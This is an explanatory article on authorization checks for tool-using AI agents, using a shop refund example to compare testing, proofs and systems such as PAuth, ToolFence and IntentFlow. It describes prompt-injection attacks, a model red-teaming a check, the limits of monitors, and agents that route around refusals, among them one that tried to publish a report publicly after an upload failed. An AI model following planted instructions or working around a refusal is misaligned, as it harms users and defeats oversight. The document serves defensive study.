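This saving works only if every route passes the arguments on unchanged, and Shaw found an exception. The hook for coding agents measured the size of each call with a library that rejects whole numbers of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more. The hook treated the library's error as "input too large" and never sent the call to the decision point. By default, it then left the call to the coding agent's own permission rules; with the safer setting, it refused the call but recorded no decision. The other three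 routes sent the same numbers to the decision point, which correctly denied the calls. So testers should also send a few unusual values through each route, especially if it has its own size limit or parser.

Oathpost's 186 handwritten cases had missed this fault. Shaw found it with 1,360 generated cases that had no expected answers and only required all routes to agree. This method covers many values with little effort, but it can't find a mistake that every route shares. When Shaw damaged code shared by the system's two policy engines, five of the changes caused failures only in tests with handwritten expected answers.

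Another common method, pairwise testing, picks a small set of cases in which every pair of values occurs at least once. Nine of the 27 cells are enough. But those nine would include Ana calling `change_payout_account` on only one of the three routes. Only that pair exposes the batch fault, and only on the batch route, so the tests would have a one-in-three chance of finding it. Pairwise testing suits the less important arguments. For tools that move money or reveal private data, the developer should test every caller on every route.

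Some cells may be impossible to test. For example, if the shop's program never saves a call to `read_order`, there is no saved call to resume. The report should list such cells as untested, with a reason, and never count them as passes. Shaw's tests couldn't run 77% of the cases through the coding-agent hook. Most of those cases were blocked by the test program, so better tests could reach them.

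The others can indicate a gap in production. For example, a rule may limit which web addresses a tool can contact, but if a call reaches Oathpost's decision point without an address, the system treats the rule as not applicable and allows the call. The rule would therefore not protect an operator who relied on it at a gateway that doesn't supply addresses.

### How Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate

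Mellafe Zuvic thoroughly tested a single decision function, ScopeGate, the check that Mellafe Zuvic had proposed for refunds and payout changes. The tests included 48 inputs meant to get past it. Some altered an account name with capital letters, spaces, invisible characters or lookalike letters. Others used the wrong type of value, changed the tool's name, left out a required idempotency key or gave a strange amount. The published version denied all 48.

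One of the strange amounts was NaN, which an earlier version had let through. A reviewer could easily have approved the faulty rule, because "deny any amount above the ceiling" reads like the policy it is meant to enforce. The test found the flaw because somebody had thought to try NaN as an amount, and it now helps catch the same mistake in later versions.

Mellafe Zuvic also had a language model, GLM-5.2, attack the check over 40 rounds. After each refusal, the model received the reason and could adjust its next attempt. ScopeGate denied all 29 unauthorized calls the model produced. The other attempts were nine malformed calls and two permitted calls, which went through. This test is more demanding than a fixed list, but an attacker might make far more effort than one model over 40 rounds.

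ScopeGate denied none of the ten legitimate calls that two other models made. Even if those calls were a random sample of ordinary use, ten is so few that ScopeGate could still wrongly refuse up to about a quarter of legitimate calls. A shop should replay several hundred of its own past refunds before it turns on such a check.

All these tests sent calls to ScopeGate, so they couldn't reveal a route that bypasses it. Adding the 48 inputs to the shop's matrix would test many more arguments but no new routes.

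### What static analysis and proof add

Tests can show that a particular call failed on a particular route, but they can't cover every amount, or a route that nobody listed. Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can follow routes that no test uses. The static analyser that Huang and colleagues built for MCP servers checks for authorization on each path to a sensitive operation. It is well suited to finding a routine like `batch`, which reaches the refund function without a check. But it can't determine whether Ana's limit should be $100 or $1,000, or detect that somebody has copied the payment key into a script on another machine.

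An installed product can also check fewer paths than an analysis of its design predicts. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths, and a kernel-level control could in principle check at least 13 of them from its position in the operating system. They then tested one such product, ActPlane, on 15 actions. Eight bypassed it, including all seven tool calls, because the product had no hook for them. The experiment covered only four of the 15 paths, so the predictions for the other 11 remain untested.

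A proof can cover every possible input. *Agenra*, by Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), is a policy language with an authorization core written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs about the code. The core tracks which permissions a task has, how often the agent has used them, and where the values in a call came from. Among other things, Shivakumar and colleagues proved properties of how the core allocates permissions and uses up single-use approvals. For the shop, a similar proof could show that `decide` never lets Ana refund more than $100, whatever the amount, order or history, which the matrix can't show because it tests only six amounts.

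The proofs don't cover the code around the core. In *Agenra*, Python code translates the policy, passes each call to Lean and runs the tool. The proofs assume that this code runs exactly the operation and arguments that Lean checked. They also assume complete mediation. If the framework logged a refusal and then ran the tool anyway, the agent would delete the file even though the proofs were valid. The shop's batch and resume faults were in this surrounding code, so a proof about `decide` would not have revealed them.

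A proof also depends on accurate descriptions of the tools. In one experiment, Shivakumar and colleagues registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it had, and the core let through a deletion that the description didn't mention. The policy can be incomplete too. In their main example, an agent may send the public part of a report to one person, but the original policy required the text to be public without requiring it to come from the report. When the researchers replayed calls that agents had made in earlier trials, the core correctly applied that policy and admitted five calls with text from elsewhere. A new rule about the text's origin blocked all five.

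Formal methods are especially helpful when permissions can be used only a limited number of times. Suppose an agent has one permission to delete file A once and another to delete file B once, and somebody widens the second to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first and this uses up the widened permission, it can no longer delete B, but it can delete A again. Testing each call separately would show that both deletions are allowed and miss the problem. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy changes, and their checks approved all 21 that kept existing workflows intact and none of the 30 that broke one.

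*Agenra* can also search every sequence of calls up to a chosen length in a model of the tools. It reports separately when a policy is safe only because the agent can't complete the task, which serves the same purpose as including permitted calls in an ordinary test. Search time grows quickly with sequence length. For the report example, searching sequences of up to six events took 0.8 seconds, and searching sequences of up to eight took 154 seconds.

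For most developers, tests on every route are the best place to start, because they run the real program, including the parts a proof would assume are correct. Static analysis can then look for routes the tests missed. A proof of the decision code makes most sense where many applications share that code or where one wrong decision would do serious harm.

### Tools that arrive while the program is running

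A test in the build can't cover tools that appear later, when an agent connects to a new MCP server or a server it already uses adds a tool. The running program therefore also has to compare the registry with the policy. ScopeGate denies any tool that its policy doesn't list, so a new tool stays unusable until somebody writes a rule for it. That will annoy users who expected the tool to work at once, but otherwise a third-party tool would run under rules that nobody chose for it.

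The rule should apply to a particular version of the tool. The program can store a digest of the tool's name, description and schema, and treat the tool as new if any of them changes. This won't detect a server that changes what the tool does without changing any of these, so the rule also has to limit which credentials the tool can use.

Once a rule exists, the shop can generate the new tool's tests from the registry. With three callers and three routes, each new tool adds nine combinations to test, plus any cases its arguments require. These tests should run in a test copy of the system, since a forbidden call that succeeds could do real damage. In production, the program can send one call with harmless arguments from a test account that has no permissions, and enable the tool only after the check refuses that call.

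Some tools never enter the registry. In Leong's trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro made three calls to a code-execution tool that had a name from the model's provider and wasn't on the gate's list. The test program returned a placeholder result and ran nothing, so the trials can't show whether the gate would have covered a real tool of that kind. If a provider runs such a tool on its own servers, the shop's check never receives the call, so the shop has to switch the tool off in the provider's settings or make sure it can't reach anything valuable.

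New routes are harder to catch than new tools, because a developer can add one without changing the registry. The tests should run after every change to code that uses the `TOOLS` table. If somebody still adds a route without a test, the nightly comparison with the payment provider's records will reveal it after the first refund that has no matching authorization decision.

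## What can a correct check still not stop?

Ana asks the agent to refund $80 on order 1042 because a lamp arrived broken. While looking into the complaint, the agent reads a message from the buyer of order 1055 saying that the lamp refund belongs on order 1055. The agent follows the message and calls `issue_refund` for $80 on that order. Ana may refund up to $100, the order belongs to her shop, its buyer paid more than $80, and nobody has refunded it before. The check therefore allows the call, and the money goes to the wrong customer.

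Every rule in the check is correct. Tomorrow Ana might want to refund $80 on order 1055, and the call would be identical. A rule based only on the caller, the tool, the arguments and the order can't block the unwanted refund without also blocking the wanted one.

### One call, two justifications

*Same Action, Different Justification*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests whether defences can distinguish between paired cases that contain the same irreversible action, with the same tool, target and parameters. The two cases in each pair differ only in whether a verified chain of steps connects the action to a request from an authenticated user.

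*Same Action, Different Justification* reports that keyword filters separated none of the pairs. A language model that judged the user's input together with the action separated the two kinds of pair in which the user's intent was visible, and scored 0% on the other three. With three stronger models as judges, results varied on ambiguous requests but stayed near zero when the two sides of a pair differed in what authority someone had delegated or in whether the chain could be verified. When the chain could not be verified, the judges usually erred by allowing the action.

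The keyword filters' score follows from the design, since the two actions are identical. But the stronger judges' failure suggests that they lacked information and that a better model wouldn't have helped.

The paper's own check, Causal-Chain Authorization, receives trusted records of where an action originated, what authority was delegated and which steps the audit log covers. It separated all five kinds of pair, with a median delay of 0.1 milliseconds. But those records contain the facts that differ within each pair, so the result is little evidence of how reliably a company could collect them. An intact chain can also contain wrong information. If Ana tells the agent to refund whichever order the customer's message names, the chain from her request to the refund is complete even when the message names the wrong order.

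### Rules made from the user's task

Besides enforcing Ana's general limit, the server could apply a rule based on her current request. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Beyond OAuth*, noting that a $500 spending limit doesn't mean an agent asked to pay $100 may pay $499.

In their system, PAuth, each server works out for itself which calls a task requires. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it, and every server involved gets a copy. Suppose Ana writes, "If order 1042 arrived late, refund its shipping fee." On the refund service, a language model that sees no outside material translates this into a short program. Ordinary code then reduces the program to the parts that determine the refund call, which Sharma and colleagues call a natural-language slice:

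```
let order = orders.read_order("1042")
assert order.arrived_late
refunds.issue_refund("1042", order.shipping_fee)
```

Ana's sentence doesn't include the amount, so the refund service needs evidence of it. The order service signs each value it returns, along with a record of the call that produced it. The agent passes this signed "envelope" to the refund service, which verifies the signature, confirms that the order was late and compares the fee with the amount in the call. If the fee was $12, a $13 refund or any refund on order 1055 wouldn't match the slice, so PAuth would prompt the user about the call.

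Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634. When the tasks spelled out every value, all 100 ran without a question to the user. With the original wording, only 71 did, because the other 29 left something for the agent to find out, such as a new colleague's details in somebody's message.

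People often use agents for that kind of task. PAuth lets the agent look up the missing value, write it into the task and ask the user to sign the new version. That returns the decision to Ana, who would have to notice that the agent had filled in 1055 instead of 1042. Each server can also read the whole task and pays for its own translation, which cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model.

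*ToolFence* derives a policy from the user's request before the agent reads any outside material, and it can add permissions while the task is running. Each permission covers one tool, restricts where its sensitive arguments can come from, and limits the stage of the task at which the agent may use it and the number of uses. If Ana asks for one $80 refund on order 1042, a second identical call fails because the permission has no uses left. When the agent needs a step that the policy doesn't cover, a separate model reviews the proposed call. If the reviewer approves, the agent must propose the call again, and the call must pass the ordinary check.

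In an experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, planted instructions and false memories succeeded in 45.4% of cases without a defence and in 5.1% with *ToolFence*. Without the checks on argument values, the rate rose to 24.0%. Without the reviewer, attacks were no more successful, but the fixed rules blocked so many legitimate steps that the agent completed only 35.8% of its tasks while under attack, compared with 44.3% with the full system and 40.1% with no defence.

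Attacks that unfold over a long task are harder to stop. On a benchmark of such attacks, *ToolFence* reduced their success rate against Qwen3-max from 76.3% to 29.4%. The reviewer sometimes approved a harmful step when an attacker had spread instructions over several records to make the step look necessary for the task.

In another experiment, *ToolFence* wrongly accepted 5 of 285 unauthorized proposals. All five came from a task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. A rule made from a request can't correct an error in that request, so if Ana copies "1055" from the misleading message into her instructions, the rule will authorize the wrong refund.

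### Where did the argument come from?

A check can also trace each argument to its source, or provenance. In the opening example, the number 1055 came from a customer's message. A provenance check could reject it, because customers aren't allowed to choose which order the shop refunds.

A provenance check doesn't stop a wrong value that comes from a trusted source. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". The agent looks in the company directory and picks the legal team's address. The directory is trustworthy, but the user never authorized that recipient. Ameur and colleagues call such values "trusted-but-unauthorized". An old email thread or an outdated directory can produce one without an attacker. At the shop, the agent might search the order database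 for a customer's surname and choose the wrong one of two results.

Their system, IntentFlow, accepts a sensitive argument only if its source is acceptable for that kind of argument and its value matches what the user asked for. Before the agent acts, a language model turns the request into an "intent contract", which lists the expected action, recipients, files and so on. A hand-maintained directory translates phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. IntentFlow applies its strictest rules to arguments that determine whom or what a call reaches, and looser ones to content such as the body of an email.

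The table compares IntentFlow with four simpler checks. The middle columns cover 50 attacks, which used trusted-but-unauthorized values, and 50 legitimate tasks. The last column covers a broader set of attacks.

| Check | Trusted-but-unauthorized attacks that succeeded (of 50) | Legitimate tasks completed (of 50) | Broader attacks that succeeded (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance only | 50 | 50 | 101 |
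| Allowlist, in the style of Progent | 39 | 46 | 36 |
| Exact match with the request, in the style of CaMeL | 0 | 34 | 74 |
| Match with the intent contract only | 2 | 50 | 74 |
| IntentFlow | 0 | 50 | 24 |

Ameur and colleagues tested simplified versions of the checks in Progent and CaMeL, two earlier defences, so these figures don't show how the original systems compare. The CaMeL-style check accepted a value only if it appeared word for word in the request. It stopped all 50 attacks but also rejected 16 legitimate tasks in which the user had referred to a person or service by another name. IntentFlow completed those tasks because its directory contained the names.

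Even without provenance, comparing values with the intent contract stopped all but two of the attacks that used trusted-but-unauthorized values. Those two got through because the benchmark's own contract listed the attacker's destination by mistake. In the broader set, all 24 attacks that got past IntentFlow changed content, such as an email's subject line or the text of a file. IntentFlow can make sure that a message goes to the right customer, but the message may still contain a fraudulent link.

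These results probably overstate how well IntentFlow works. The researchers gave it correct intent contracts and labeled the documents that contained planted instructions. When a model wrote the contracts instead, no decision changed across 400 tasks, but Ameur and colleagues note that this benchmark hardly tests contract writing. The sensitive arguments were also identified in advance. When IntentFlow had to infer them for six outside services, it missed 25.9%, and the strict rules would not have applied to those.

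### Harm from calls that are each permitted

Some calls do harm only in combination. *Mind the GAP* (2026) gives the example of an agent that queries a patient list and then a medication database. The agent is allowed to read both, but by combining them it learns which patient takes which drug. In finance, companies often require one employee to enter a payment and another to approve it. FINOS warns in *Authorization bypass and tool-chain privilege escalation*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to financial systems, that agents could get round such rules by chaining calls that are each authorized.

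A check that tracks earlier calls can prevent some of this, as a running total does for small refunds. The shop could also cap how many orders the agent reads in an hour, so it can't assemble a customer list one order at a time. But someone has to foresee each combination of calls, and Surapani and colleagues describe limits across many calls as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

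*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent went beyond what a user had consented to in 22 of 60 runs, although every step passed its check. A guard that checked the steps together eliminated the problem, but the paper also shows that memory of earlier steps has limits as a safeguard.

But they also prove that for one kind of rule, no record of a single run is enough. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free or busy, but not why. Suppose the user is free on Tuesday and Wednesday, and the assistant offers Tuesday if Monday's busy time is an ordinary meeting, but Wednesday if it is a confidential job interview. Either offer is fine by itself, but together they show that the assistant's choice depends on a secret.

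Formally, the rule compares two runs, *t* and *t′*:

```
if    low(t) = low(t')   and   D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t'))
then  α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t'))
```

Here `low` is the stated purpose and other ordinary inputs, and `hi` is the private information the agent can read. `D` keeps only the part of `hi` that the agent may use, in this case whether each slot is free. `obs` is what the agent discloses, and `α` keeps the details of `obs` that matter to the policy, such as which slots the agent offers. If everything the agent may use is the same in two runs, what it discloses must also be the same.

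Any run agrees with itself, so a single run can never break the rule. If a monitor examines one run at a time, every flag it raises is therefore a false alarm. A monitor that never raises false alarms can never flag anything, so it misses every violation, however intelligent it is. The monitor could instead block every disclosure once the agent has read the reason for a busy slot, but then the assistant could hardly schedule anything.

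The shop would face the same problem if its agent granted refunds more readily to customers with certain surnames. Every refund would be within Ana's limit. The shop could find the bias by giving the agent pairs of complaints that differ only in the customer's name and comparing the results. A model's choices are partly random, so the shop would need many pairs, and the results would be evidence of a pattern rather than proof that any one refund was biased. Pandey and colleagues surveyed six guardrail systems and found none that compares runs.

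### What a refusal can reveal

Blocking a call can disclose information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that follows planted instructions and tries to read a salary record. The check blocks the call, so the agent receives no salary data. But a refusal that cites the record's sensitivity confirms that the record exists. If the agent then mentions this in an email it is allowed to send, the information gets out. Tracking the data doesn't catch the leak, because no data left the protected system. An attacker could also try many records to map which ones exist and which are protected.

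Chinaei connects this to the covert channels Butler Lampson described in 1973, in which programs pass information through something nobody intended for communication. Here the agent's memory of the refusal carries the information.

Chinaei's defence records each refusal, treats the agent's next tool call as influenced by it, and blocks that call. It misses a leak if the agent first makes a harmless call or waits. It also blocks legitimate work. For example, if the server refuses Ana's $800 refund and the agent then tries to look up the order for her, the defence blocks the lookup. The published algorithm records the second refusal too, so a single denial could apparently stop a series of calls. Chinaei tested the defence on three constructed scenarios without a live model, which shows that the mechanism can work but not how often it would block legitimate work.

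Revealing less in each refusal seems better for most services. The shop's refund function already returns the same answer for a missing order and for another shop's order. The shop can also keep the detailed reason in its own log and alert somebody when one account collects many refusals. But an agent that receives only "refused" can't tell Ana that Ben could approve the refund. The server can safely explain a limit that Ana already knows about and stay vague about records she isn't allowed to see.

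An agent may also respond to a refusal by trying to do the task another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents do this by design when somebody denies a request. Ordinary failures can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but was stopped by an automated check.

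### What do stricter checks cost?

Every system that compares calls with the user's wishes will meet some it can't classify, and refusing them blocks legitimate work. In one of Ameur and colleagues' tests, which focused on the services a call contacts, IntentFlow stopped every attack but completed only 14 of 30 legitimate tasks. When it asked the user about the unclear cases, it completed 28, though that figure assumes the user always answers correctly.

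A check that asks the user for approval can't stop a dangerous call if the user approves it. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, but user approval is still a weak safeguard when it depends on people reading every prompt in a long session.

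The wording of an approval prompt can also make it impossible for the user to decide well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically, often because users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear what it would do to the files.

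Tired users also grant broad, lasting approvals. Like those PraisonAI stored, these approvals can authorize later calls, even in a different task (*When Consent Outlives Context*, 2026). In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 fixed advisories from three agent products. In 12, an approval didn't cover the effect the agent produced. In the other five, it remained in force after the facts behind it had changed.

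Asking users to approve a whole plan or task, rather than each action, may help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read the plans. PAuth similarly asks for one signature on a whole task. In its tests, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls, so approving each call would have meant many more decisions.

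Anthropic now has a model review each action instead of asking the user. In the same experiment, this check caught 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, although Anthropic was testing its own product. It missed 116 of 1,053, so it can supplement the limit in the shop's refund function but can't replace it.

Rules also need upkeep. IntentFlow depended on hand-written lists of people, services and their various names, and an entry that pointed to the wrong address made it reject legitimate tasks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar burden with sandboxes, which restrict what an agent's programs can reach. They are safe, but somebody has to configure each new capability. A company that can't keep such lists current will either block its own staff or loosen the rules until they stop little.

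### When are simple rules enough?

Many deployments may not need any of this. Ameur and colleagues replayed 20 attacks and 20 legitimate tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for agents. The Progent-style allowlist blocked 19 of the attacks and completed every legitimate task. IntentFlow blocked all 20 attacks but completed only 15 of the tasks. With so few cases, blocking one more attack is weak evidence of better security, and failing five of 20 legitimate tasks would frustrate users.

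The allowlist did well because the legitimate tasks used only a few destinations. An allowlist suits the shop's payout account for the same reason. Simple rules can also limit the damage from a call that the check can't recognise as unwanted. If refunds always go back to the card that paid for the order, and never exceed what the buyer paid, an attacker must have bought something first. Ana's limit and a maximum daily total further reduce the possible loss.

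The shop can even prevent the refund on order 1055 without interpreting any language. When Ana opens order 1042 in the support app and asks for a refund, the app can fix the order number for that task and remove it from the arguments that the model fills in, so the model cannot choose order 1055. Sharma and colleagues cite an older version of this idea, in which dragging a file onto an upload box authorizes the upload of only that file. This approach works whenever a person can select the item they mean.

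This kind of allowlist stops working when the agent has to choose among many legitimate targets. In the table above, one let through 39 of the 50 trusted-but-unauthorized attacks because the wrong recipients and services were also on the list. An assistant that handles a whole company's email can't have a short list of recipients, and its users won't select each one in advance. It also reads text from strangers all day, and nobody can recall a confidential file once it has gone to the wrong customer. For that kind of agent, comparing each recipient with the user's request is probably worth the extra work, even if some legitimate emails have to wait for the user's answer.
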